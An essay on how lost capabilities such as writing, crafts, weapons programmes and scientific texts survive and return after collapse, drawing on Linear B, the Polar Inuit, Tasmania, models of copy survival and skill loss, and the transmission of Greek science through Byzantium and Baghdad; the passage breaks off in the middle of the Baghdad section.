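# How lost capabilities return after defeat or collapse

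## What can survive a defeat or a collapse

Societies, states, disease-causing organisms and machines can all lose an ability and later regain it. A people can stop writing and start again generations later. A state can lose its army or its weapons programme and rebuild it, and a disease can vanish from every country while laboratories keep frozen samples of the virus. Historians of technology, arms-control analysts, public-health officials, computer scientists and students of global catastrophe all have to ask when an ability that has vanished from sight is gone and when it can return. People who think about the fall of civilisation hope for a return, while those who have beaten a weapons programme or a disease fear one. In both cases, whether the ability can return depends largely on what survives the defeat or collapse.

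A *capability* is the ability to do a particular thing reliably, such as baking good loaves every morning. Baking one good loaf by luck does not count. A *carrier* is anything a capability survives in. A baker's capability survives in the recipe card, the baker's hands, the oven, the shop as a working business and the jar of live sourdough starter. Other capabilities may survive in weapons designers, stocks of uranium, frozen virus or the weights of a language model, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds.

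A capability is *dormant* when nobody is using it but its carriers survive well enough for someone to restore it. For example, a bakery that has shut for the winter with its starter in the fridge has a dormant capability to make its bread. A *latent* capability is a dormant one that is inside the system itself but that ordinary tests do not reveal. An adult who spoke Polish until age five, for instance, may fail a vocabulary test but still pick the language up faster than a beginner.

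A capability is in *apparent defeat* when nobody can see it at work any longer, whether or not its carriers are gone. Bindweed cut to the ground is apparently defeated, whatever the condition of its roots. *Collapse* is a large and lasting loss of a society's organisation, technology and economic capacity, short of extinction. A small-scale example is a town where the mine, shops, school and council have all been closed for decades but some families still live. *Reconstitution* means that those who had a capability before, or their successors, rebuild it, as when former members of a disbanded choir meet again to sing from the old scores.

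### Written knowledge and practised skill

Documents hold only part of most capabilities. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge. *Explicit knowledge* can be put into words or symbols, so a stranger can store, copy and use it, as with the amounts of flour and water in a bread recipe. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice or from another person and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as knowing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough. Because tacit knowledge is held by people, they argued, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented" if design work stopped and no new designers learned the craft.

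Carrigan (2007) gives an example in *Learning to build the bomb*. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. They lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks in the meantime. An instruction to wear gloves is easy to write down, however. Better records would preserve this kind of tacit knowledge, which nobody thought to record, but not the kind that is hard to put into words.

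Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* collects cases in which written knowledge was not enough to reproduce a technology. It starts from the chemist Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, yet builders elsewhere often failed until they hired someone who had already built one. Soviet scientists had stolen plans of the American bomb but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, because they had to create an industry and reinvent its working practices. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had full access to the first laboratory's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying out novel designs and materials, which may have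 contributed to the failures.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. This seems about right for his cases, but they mostly concern newcomers. A group that once had the skill may be better placed than a newcomer if some of its veterans are alive, or no better placed if none are. The amount of skill a task requires can also change. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with a knack for it. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any trained user can run. A successor who inherits the machine needs less skill than the pioneers did, but is stuck if it breaks and nobody can make another.

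### Five conditions for a return

A capability comes back when all of the following hold:

1. A carrier survives.
2. Someone can read it or use it.
3. The materials exist, including tools, energy and whatever the work consumes.
4. Someone wants the ability back, enough to pay for it.
5. Nobody prevents them in time.

The conditions are all necessary, so having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. A library of intact engineering manuals is useless to people who cannot read the language or who have no steel.

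A modern seed collection met all five conditions. ICARDA, an agricultural research centre for dry regions, kept its main collection in Syria. Between 2008 and 2014 it sent 116,476 seed samples, 80% of that collection, to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic. War drove the last staff out of the Syrian genebank in 2014. From 2015 ICARDA withdrew its duplicates and grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, taking back the last 24,049 samples in September 2019. According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*, the seeds returned in 2015 and 2017 germinated well, and ICARDA has since deposited new seed of 42,729 samples in the vault. Carriers survived, trained staff knew how to grow them, land and money were available, the organisation wanted its collection back, and the war did not reach the new sites. The case was also easy because ICARDA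 had planned for the loss, was still operating, and needed the copies within about a year of losing the originals.

### The arithmetic of copies

Keeping several copies is the obvious protection for a carrier. Suppose that each of *n* copies survives with probability *s*, and that the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of another. A given copy perishes with probability 1 − *s*, so all of them perish with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one survives is

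1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

Having many copies can make content likely to survive even if each copy will probably be lost. If each of 20 copies independently has a 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is about 64%. With 59 copies, it is about 95%.

*Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough estimate of how much medieval heroic and chivalric fiction has survived in six European languages. It uses a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, treating each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. If many works survive in exactly one manuscript and few in exactly two, many others probably survive in none. In this case, 326 works had one manuscript and 143 had two. The estimator squares the first number and divides by twice the second, which gives about 372 lost works in addition to the 799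 known. By this estimate, about 68% of the works survive, but only 9% of the manuscripts (3,648 of roughly 40,600). Both percentages are upper bounds, because the method estimates the minimum that must have existed.

The formula correctly predicts that works survived at a far higher rate than manuscripts, but it overestimates the rate for works. Dividing the estimated manuscripts by the estimated works gives an average of about 35 copies per work. If each copy had an independent 9% chance of surviving, about 96% of works should have survived. Much of the shortfall probably comes from uneven copying, which makes the average number of copies a poor guide to survival. A few favourites had a great many manuscripts while many works had only one or two, and extra copies of a favourite don't help other works survive. Kestemont and colleagues point to this unevenness in French, where they estimate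 that 54% of works survived. Irish scribes spread their effort more evenly, and the estimate there is 81%, although individual Irish manuscripts also survived more often.

The other weak point is the assumption that copies perish independently. *Common-cause loss* is the destruction of many copies or carriers by one event: a traveller who keeps a laptop and its backup disk in the same bag can lose both to one thief. Let *c* be the probability of an event that destroys everything at once. The chance of survival becomes

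(1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*],

and no number of copies can raise it above 1 − *c*. With a 30% chance of such an event, the twenty copies that gave 64% now give 45%. A hundred copies, which would give over 99% if independent, give 70%, and a million would also give 70%. Moving copies apart does what adding them cannot. If fifty of the hundred go to a second site that faces its own, separate 30% risk, the chance rises to about 87%. The Svalbard vault protected the Syrian seeds by its distance from the war, and one duplicate there was worth more than many in the next building.

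The formula applies only to carriers that can replace one another, such as two copies of the same manual. It doesn't apply to a manual and a machinist, because a manual can't replace a machinist. If a capability needs documents, people and equipment, and each independently has a 64% chance of surviving, the chance that all three survive is only about 26%.

### Decay

Carriers also wear out. If a carrier has a half-life *h*, the time in which its chance of surviving falls by half, its chance of lasting for a time *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). With a half-life of fifty years, each copy has the 5% chance used above after about 216 years, and the chance that at least one of twenty copies survives is 64%. After 500 years, each copy has about a tenth of one per cent chance, and the chance for the twenty together is 2%. Doubling the number of copies then keeps the overall chance the same for only roughly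 one more half-life, or fifty years, so someone has to use or copy the carrier before it is gone.

Copying can let a text outlast its individual manuscripts. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) simulated a population of manuscripts, each with a fixed chance per season of being copied and another of perishing. They ran the simulation for 250 years with copying and 250 without, looking for rates that reproduced the surviving French chivalric texts. In the best fit, the average manuscript was copied about twice in its lifetime. Individual manuscripts had a half-life of 40 to 60 years, but the texts had a half-life of close to 500 years. An estimated 1% of manuscripts and 40 to 50% of works survived, a lower survival estimate than the ecological method gives for French.

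A text can still die out when its manuscripts are copied at twice the rate they are lost. In this type of process, a text that begins as a single manuscript dies out with probability equal to the loss rate divided by the copy rate, here one half, even if copying never stops. If it begins with three manuscripts, the probability is one eighth. The risk is greatest at the start, and the texts that eventually vanished in the simulation had a half-life of only about 30 years. The model omits fashion, plague and war, among other things, and does not reproduce the way real manuscripts cluster around a few popular works. The difference between how long a copy lasts and how long a text lasts is the more dependable finding.

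Skills fade much faster than written records. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 457 reports on practised skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. People whose performance has declined may not have to relearn the skill from nothing, however. Organisations may retain skills better than individuals do. Earlier research on American shipyards in the Second World War had reported rapid forgetting, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the archives and found far lower rates, possibly zero. But those yards were still operating and launching ships. Once a yard has closed and laid off its workers, their skills can last no longer than they live.

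### Recoverable and permanent loss

People who study humanity's long-term prospects care whether a society can recover from a collapse. A temporary collapse may kill a large part of the population and impoverish generations, but still leave open most of what humanity could later do, which a permanent collapse closes off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible. A society might remain reduced for centuries and still be able to recover, so neither a failure to recover by some date nor an estimate that rebuilding would be slow shows that a collapse is permanent. Anyone who calls a collapse irreversible has to explain why the survivors and their descendants could never rebuild, which takes evidence beyond the scale of the damage. The paper also requires a recovered society to have enough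 capacity for a viable future, but not to resemble the old one.

If a catastrophe has probability *p*, and humanity would avoid permanent loss after it with probability *Q*, the chance of permanent loss by that route is *p* × (1 − *Q*). For illustration, if *p* is 10% and *Q* is 90%, that chance is 1%. If *Q* falls to 80%, the chance doubles to 2%, just as it would if the catastrophe became twice as likely. Carriers that survive a disaster can therefore matter as much as measures that prevent one, provided that they raise *Q*, but it is hard to establish whether they do.

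The same calculation applies to a threat, except that survival is now the unwanted outcome. If an attacker must destroy twenty hidden stores of equipment and has a 95% chance of success at each, the chance that at least one store survives is 64%, the same as in the library example. To reduce that chance below 5%, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7% at every store. A count of destroyed sites is therefore weak evidence that a threat has been fully removed, since it may still be able to return.

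A lost capability cannot return if any one of the five conditions is absent, so destroying the carriers is only one way to prevent a return. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, competencies, institutions and the meanings that people attach to the weapons. Skills lapse if nobody practises them, but a government can revive the wish to have the weapons back much faster than it can train a designer, which Dennis estimates takes roughly ten years.

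## Skills relearned from neighbours: Greek writing and the Polar Inuit

Mainland Greece lost writing around 1200 BC and regained it some four centuries later from people elsewhere who had never lost it. The Inuit of north-west Greenland lost the skills to make kayaks, bows and fish spears, and relearned them from migrants who still made them. Neither society recovered its skills from its own records or memories.

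### A script that only palaces used

The Mycenaeans, who dominated mainland Greece and Crete in the Late Bronze Age, wrote an early form of Greek in a script now called Linear B. It had nearly ninety signs for syllables and more than a hundred others for goods such as grain, sheep and chariots. Scribes scratched the signs into damp clay tablets to record what entered and left the palace. Nobody has found a Linear B letter, law or poem. Scholars who compared the handwriting on the tablets from Pylos, one of the main palaces, count only a few dozen writers.

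Around 1200 BC the Mycenaean palaces burned or emptied, and historians still argue over how far invasion, revolt, earthquake and drought were to blame. In Big Think's *The collapse that accidentally built the modern world*, the archaeologist Eric Cline explains that the palaces' script, Linear B, disappeared too because only palace scribes had used it. He says it was out of use by about 1050 BC, but that is an outer limit, based on when Mycenaean society as a whole had gone. The last known palace tablets are from around 1200 BC. Some scribes presumably outlived their palaces, but they had no accounts to keep and no reason to train apprentices, so the skill would have died out within a lifetime.

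The documents lasted much longer. Scribes dried their tablets rather than firing them, and probably pulped and reused the clay after a year or so, but the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the last batch hard. Thousands of tablets survived in the ground, but nobody, including later Greeks, could read them for more than 3,000 years, until the English architect Michael Ventris worked out in 1952 that their language was Greek. He built on sign tables by the American classicist Alice Kober and on guesses at Cretan place names, and it helped greatly that scholars still knew Greek.

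### Societies that went on writing

The same crisis struck the whole eastern Mediterranean, and most of its peoples kept writing. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, compared eight societies and found that each followed a different course afterwards. He ranked them in the Big Think video, and the table lists his rankings alongside what happened to each society's writing.

| Society | Rank and outcome | Writing after the collapse |
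|---|---|---|
| Phoenicians | 1: flourished | Kept their alphabet and spread it through trade |
| Cypriots | 1: flourished | Kept a syllabic script |
| Assyrians, Babylonians | 2: adapted | Kept cuneiform |
| Egyptians | 3: coped, with reduced power | Kept their scripts |
| Mycenaeans, Minoans | 4: barely coped | Lost Linear B |
| Hittites | 5: collapsed | Lost cuneiform, but successor states kept a hieroglyphic script |

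Cline calls the ranking a gut feeling and would happily move Egypt up or down a place. It is still useful here because how badly a society fared does not match what happened to its writing. The Hittites did worse than the Greeks, yet one of their two scripts survived. They had used cuneiform for the archives of the capital, and it ended with the capital. The script that survived was hieroglyphs, which they had carved on public monuments, and the rulers of the smaller successor kingdoms still wanted such monuments. How many people used a script, and what they used it for, seems to have mattered at least as much as how badly their society fell.

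Wide use did not always preserve a script, however. In *The Mysterious Bronze Age Collapse with Eric Cline*, an interview with Wiener (2019), Cline describes tablets found in the houses of private merchants as well as in the palace at Ugarit, a trading city on the Syrian coast. The city's own cuneiform alphabet still disappeared when attackers destroyed Ugarit between about 1190 and 1185 BC. The alphabet had many users by Mycenaean standards, but most lived in one city, so a single disaster could harm most of them at once.

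Assyria and Babylonia never lost writing, because their kings, temples and administrations survived and still had work for scribes. They did lose trading partners, and took centuries to regain their former power. Phoenician merchants gained from the disaster by taking over sea routes after the older ports had fallen. According to Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, they carried their alphabet along with the purple dye they traded for western metals.

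Some Greeks who had settled on Cyprus were also still writing. A bronze roasting spit from a grave there, roughly 3,000 years old, bears the Greek name Opheltas in the local syllabic script. The Greeks who stopped writing were therefore those of the mainland and the Aegean islands.

### When the alphabet arrived

When the Greeks started writing again, they adapted the Phoenician alphabet, which had 22 letters, all for consonants, instead of reviving Linear B. Greek had no use for several of those consonants, so the Greeks used their letters for vowels. The Phoenician *alep*, a catch in the throat, became *alpha*. The new script had fewer than thirty signs and was far easier to learn than Linear B. It also served different purposes. Palace accounting in Linear B did not return, and much of the earliest alphabetic writing consists of names and verses on pottery. An Athenian jug of about 740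 BC has a line scratched on it marking it as a prize for whoever dances most gracefully.

The oldest Greek alphabetic inscriptions date from the eighth century BC, which puts the gap at a little over 400 years. Some scholars think this is too long. In the 1970s the Israeli epigrapher Joseph Naveh argued that the Greeks must have borrowed the alphabet around 1100 BC, because their early letters and their freedom to write in either direction resemble Semitic writing of that time. If he was right, the gap was closer to one century. The American archaeologist Rhys Carpenter had argued in the 1930s that the alphabet arrived shortly before the first inscriptions, since nothing earlier had been found. Later finds suggest a date between the two, but nearer to Carpenter's. Excavators at Gordion in central Turkey have found writing in the closely related Phrygian alphabet from about 800 BC, and the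 Greek alphabet is probably at least as old.

If the Greeks adopted the alphabet early, centuries of their writing must have vanished. This could have happened, because people of the time wrote on wood, wax, leather and papyrus, which rarely last in Greek soil. Divers recovered a folding wooden writing tablet from a ship that sank off southern Turkey in the fourteenth century BC, and even the Linear B clay records survive only because fires baked them. But pottery does last, and archaeologists have large quantities of it from the tenth and ninth centuries, almost all without writing. Scratched names and verses become fairly common only after about 750 BC. It seems more likely that very few people wrote in those earlier centuries than that writers never marked their cups.

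Greeks evidently needed more than contact with literate neighbours to relearn writing. Tenth-century graves at Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, contained goods from the Near East, and a grave near Knossos held a bronze bowl with a Phoenician inscription from around 900 BC. Some Greeks therefore had the chance to learn long before the first known Greek inscriptions. They may have had little use for writing until trade and settlements overseas grew.

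These finds also help show how dark the Greek "Dark Age" was. Science News describes the term as a mistake that researchers made until the 1980s, though Cline still spoke of "the world's first Dark Age" when Wiener interviewed him in 2015. The survivors developed their pottery, burials and houses from Mycenaean ones, and Cline notes that the names of the gods continued too. But he also rejects calling the period just a "transition", because such bland words hide a great deal of misery and because the Mycenaean political system ended completely. Skills that households needed, such as potting and building, survived, but "Dark Age" still seems a fair term for what happened to writing, which had belonged to an institution.

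### Kayaks and bows in north-west Greenland

The Polar Inuit, who call themselves Inughuit, are the most northerly indigenous people in the world and numbered fewer than 300 around 1900. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call theirs the best-documented case of a small, isolated group losing useful technology. The American explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861, reported that the Inughuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch Arctic char. Without these tools they could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few char, though the fish were plentiful in local streams. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in.

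The tools returned in the 1860s, when a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq led a few families on a journey of several years from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada. The newcomers married into the community, and LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016) report in *Living on the Edge* that a century later about 38% of the population could trace ancestry to them. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Inughuit took up the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

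The Inughuit remembered kayaks, leisters and bows, but did not know how to make them and could not work it out. Their later kayaks are further evidence that they learned from the migrants. Around 1900 they were building large, broad kayaks like those of Baffin Island, rather than the small, sleek ones of West Greenland, and the design took about half a century to shift back towards the West Greenland type. The Phoenician shapes and names of Greek letters are similar evidence of where the Greek alphabet came from.

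Boyd and colleagues write that the loss "apparently" followed an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older and more knowledgeable people, who were by custom buried with their belongings. On that account the Inughuit went without the tools for about forty years. The epidemic is a good example of common-cause loss, since it would have removed both the makers and the tools that others could have copied. But the date is almost certainly too late. The Inughuit first met Europeans when the British naval officer John Ross reached them in 1818, and LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, place the loss of kayaks and bows before that meeting. LeMoine and colleagues put it "some generations" before the migrants came. The gap was therefore at least 44 years and probably a good deal longer.

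The Inughuit may not have been without kayaks for much longer than that, though. In 1921 an explorer found the remains of a kayak at Morris Bay, north of their settlements. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen radiocarbon-dated pieces of caribou antler from it, and the result was surprisingly recent. They concluded in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) that people in the region had their own kayaking tradition until shortly before the colonial period. In *The Morris Bay Kayak* (2016), they reconstructed the frame but still wrote of an "apparent loss" and called the role of kayak hunting in Inughuit history poorly understood. A loss in the later eighteenth century would fit all of this, but nobody has a firm date.

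The evidence for the epidemic is also thin. The story appears in a 1908 book by the Danish-Greenlandic explorer Knud Rasmussen, who had stayed with the Inughuit in 1903 and 1904, about a century after the event. LeMoine and colleagues think a massive epidemic is the likely cause, while LeMoine and Darwent list several factors, including the colder climate of the Little Ice Age, when more sea ice would have left less open water for kayaks.

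A shortage of wood may also have mattered. Vitale and Grønnow (2024), in *Of Skin and Bones*, examined a dogsled that Ross acquired in 1818. Its makers had lashed together 89 pieces, many of them from older sleds and tools. Nearly all were whale and walrus bone and ivory, and only three small pieces were wood. Vitale and Grønnow infer that the Inughuit had been cut off from trade, and probably from other Inuit, for at least some decades. Whalers later brought wood, which had become an important material for sleds by the 1860s.

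Vitale and Grønnow do not discuss kayaks, but their dates make it harder to attribute the loss to missing knowledge alone. Qitdlarssuaq's party arrived around the time wood was becoming easier to get, so the Inughuit gained teachers and materials in the same period. A shortage of wood is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Inuit elsewhere made bows partly from horn and antler, and the memory of tools that nobody could make suggests that knowledge was missing too. Still, accounts that blame a single plague make the case look simpler than it is. The sled also shows that the Inughuit had not lost their skill in general, since it takes an excellent craftsman to build a fast sled out of scraps.

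A British expedition shows how hard Arctic skills are to reinvent without a teacher. In 1846 Sir John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island, in Arctic Canada, with food for three years and a large library. When food ran short the crews abandoned the ships, and all of them died in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to sew skin clothes, catch seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. Boyd and colleagues use the contrast to argue that intelligence cannot replace knowledge that a people has built up over many generations.

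### A model of skill loss

An epidemic can destroy a skill in a season. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposed a slower process that depends on how many people are learning the skill, in which it decays over generations even while people keep teaching it.

Suppose *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, for instance the best net-maker. Copying is imperfect, so most end up less skilled than the person they copied. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. Henrich described the results with a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The most common result, at the curve's peak, is below the copied person's skill by an amount α, the typical loss in copying. The parameter β measures how widely the results are spread.

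The next generation copies the best of these learners, and the best of a large group is usually further above the ordinary than the best of a small one. For a Gumbel curve, the best of *N* results lies on average β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 2.9β with ten learners and 7.5β with a thousand. The new generation gains this much by copying the best person and loses α in the copying, so average skill changes in each generation by

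−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

If the result is positive, the skill improves over time. If it is negative, the skill declines. Setting it to zero gives the smallest number of learners that can maintain the skill:

*N* = *e*^(α/β − 0.577).

The ratio α/β therefore measures how hard a skill is to pass on. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 616 learners, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. Each additional point multiplies the requirement by about 2.7. A wide spread of results helps because more learners do unusually well by luck, and everyone copies them next.

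A fall in population therefore causes some skills to decline but not others. A hard skill with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners it improves by about 0.9β per generation, and with 1,000 it declines by about 0.5β. An easier skill with a ratio of 5 needs only 83 learners, so it improves in both populations. The decline stops before reaching zero because people settle on simpler versions of the tool that they can still pass on reliably.

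*N* counts everyone in regular enough contact to learn from the same experts, which can be many more people than live in one camp. A small community can therefore maintain difficult skills as long as it has neighbours to learn from. If a quarter of 300 Inughuit were learning a craft, those 75 learners could by themselves maintain only skills with a ratio below about 4.9. Losing contact with other Inuit might then have mattered as much as any epidemic. This is only an illustration, because Henrich gave no measured values of α and β for any real tool. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them.

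### Tasmania

Henrich's own example was Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Mainlanders, 200 km to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets, boomerangs and hafted axes. Henrich estimated from a population of 4,000 that 800 to 1,000 people would have been learning any one skill.

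Some of the difference was a real loss, since the earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools. At one cave site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted by the thought of eating fish. The evidence on fishing is disputed, because the early fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. In that case, the Tasmanians never fished much. Henrich replied that his argument does not depend on fishing.

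The Tasmanians did not take up bone tools or fishing again in the thousands of years before Europeans arrived. This fits what happened in Greece and Greenland, where people relearned lost skills from Phoenician traders and Qitdlarssuaq's party. The Tasmanians had no boat that could bring them such a teacher across 200 km of sea.

Other researchers doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything they needed. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that their technology was adequate for their environment. Henrich answered such arguments by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is at least as cold and has similar seals, birds and shellfish. Its people used bows, barbed spears, nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed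 in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence that complex tools can be useful on a cold coast, but it is weaker evidence for the model, since two regions can differ in many ways besides the number of learners.

### The dispute over population size

The most damaging objection to the Tasmanian example came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They pointed out that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mined ochre and learned many songs and dances. The model predicts that hard skills disappear before easy ones, but Tasmanians dropped an easy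 skill and kept harder ones. The two sides also disagree about the facts, since Henrich described the same canoes as crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull.

Vaesen and colleagues also questioned the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, the link between population size and skill disappears. A group that has lost its best net-makers can also spend more time learning to make nets, or rely more on other food, instead of switching to a simpler tool.

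Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed stays the same unless *p* is zero. They also cited field studies in which people learn from their parents and later update by watching someone more successful, as Aka foragers in central Africa do with great hunters. This answers the point about parents fairly well. They did not answer the point about Tasmania, leaving the evidence for a separate paper and saying that little in the theory depends on one case.

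Comparisons across societies have given mixed results. Of the eight studies Vaesen and colleagues found that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, six found no link between population size and the complexity of tools. Several pointed to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. Henrich and colleagues objected that these studies used census counts, which are a poor measure of *N* where groups are in close contact. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test because contact between past groups is difficult to measure. Farming societies fit the theory better. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard also co-wrote the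 2016 critique, which suggests that farmers and foragers may differ in this respect.

Laboratory tests can control group size directly. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* describes one by Maxime Derex and colleagues. They showed 366 male students a video on how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net, then randomly assigned them to groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Each student had 15 trials on a computer, which calculated how much food his design would yield, and he could switch tools at any trial. Between trials he saw the scores of the others in his group and had 40 seconds to study how to build a design. Derex and colleagues concluded that larger groups did better, but Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded the opposite, so the experiment doesn't settle much.

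Other experiments have also produced conflicting results. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one in which newcomers who could learn from five people made much more progress over the generations, on tasks such as tying complex knots, than those who could learn from only one. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), where people built paper planes, the smaller populations improved their flight distances most. Having several teachers instead of one probably helps with difficult tasks. It is much less clear that a thousand learners are better than five hundred, which is the sort of difference that matters in the Tasmanian argument.

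The disagreement matters for survivors of a disaster. If Henrich is right, a small isolated group could lose its hardest skills over several generations even if its experts survived, and contact with other groups would be the best protection. If his critics are right, the group might keep those skills by practising more. Practice cannot help once the last expert has died, and if the collapse left no neighbour intact, survivors could not relearn the skills from others as the Greeks and the Inughuit did.

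## Greek science in copied and translated manuscripts

Western Europe regained much of Greek science in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, after some six hundred years in which hardly anyone there could read it. Educated Romans had read Greek astronomy, mathematics and medicine in Greek, and translated little of the advanced work into Latin. When knowledge of Greek faded in the West, most of these books became useless there. They survived further east, where people went on copying, translating and using them. Western Europeans could therefore learn from texts as well as from neighbours, as the Greeks and the Inughuit had learned from theirs.

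The works of three Greek authors reached later readers by different routes. Claudius Ptolemy, working in Alexandria around AD 150, wrote the *Almagest*, a handbook that a trained reader could use to calculate the positions of the sun, moon and planets on any date. Galen, a physician in second-century Rome, wrote hundreds of medical works. Archimedes of Syracuse, in the third century BC, proved results about areas, volumes and floating bodies that few ancient readers could follow.

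### Copying in Constantinople

Astrologers needed Ptolemy and doctors needed Galen, so both had paying readers from the start. But in AD 192 a fire in Rome destroyed storerooms where Galen kept his library, including the only copies of some of his own works. He had been about to send duplicates to Campania, and had to rewrite some of the lost works. Scholars know the details from a letter by Galen found only in 2005, in a monastery library in Thessaloniki.

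Archimedes had far fewer readers. According to History of Information's *Survival of the Works of Archimedes was Dependent upon Three Manuscripts*, his writings survived because people in Constantinople were interested in them between the sixth and tenth centuries. Eutocius of Ascalon wrote commentaries on three of the works. Isidore of Miletus, one of the two architects of Hagia Sophia, taught them and apparently made the first collected edition. Later Byzantine scholars added other works to it.

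The next important figure was Leo the Geometer, a private teacher in ninth-century Constantinople. According to the Archimedes Palimpsest's *The History of the Archimedes Manuscript*, Arabs captured one of Leo's students in 830, and the student's account of him led the caliph to invite Leo to Baghdad. Leo stayed in Constantinople, where the emperor Theophilus had him teach the public in a church. In the late 850s Bardas, the emperor's deputy, founded a school in the palace under Leo, whose staff included a geometer and an astronomer. Two surviving manuscripts of Archimedes contain inscriptions praising Leo.

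In the same period, Byzantine scribes were replacing the separate capitals of older books with minuscule, a joined lower-case script that was quicker to write and used less parchment. Once a scribe had transcribed a book, its owner had little reason to keep the old copy. A text that nobody chose to transcribe was unlikely to survive however many old copies existed, so the change of script was a slow common-cause loss.

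Acerbi and Trizio review rival explanations of this revival in copying. One is that the causes lay inside Byzantium, and another is that Baghdad played a larger part, because demand there for Greek books may have led Byzantines to value their own. The story of Leo's invitation fits the second explanation, but an anecdote about a famous teacher is weak evidence.

### Translation in Baghdad

The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Baghdad, governed many people who could read Greek. Most of the translators were Christians who spoke Syriac, a Semitic language. Scholars had been translating Greek medical texts into Syriac since the sixth century. Undark's *The Long Strange Voyage of Ancient Scientific Texts* (2019) describes how Yahya ibn Khalid, from a powerful Persian family, commissioned the first translation of Euclid's *Elements*, and how the rest of the city's elite then began commissioning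 translations too. Paper reached Baghdad's scribes at about the same time, in the late eighth century.

Yahya was the caliph's vizier, or chief minister. His translator, al-Hajjaj ibn Yusuf ibn Matar, apparently worked from a single Greek manuscript. According to the entry *Ḥajjāj ibn Yūsuf ibn Maṭar* in The Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers (2007), al-Hajjaj produced a more sophisticated version of the *Elements* for the caliph al-Ma'mun in the 820s.

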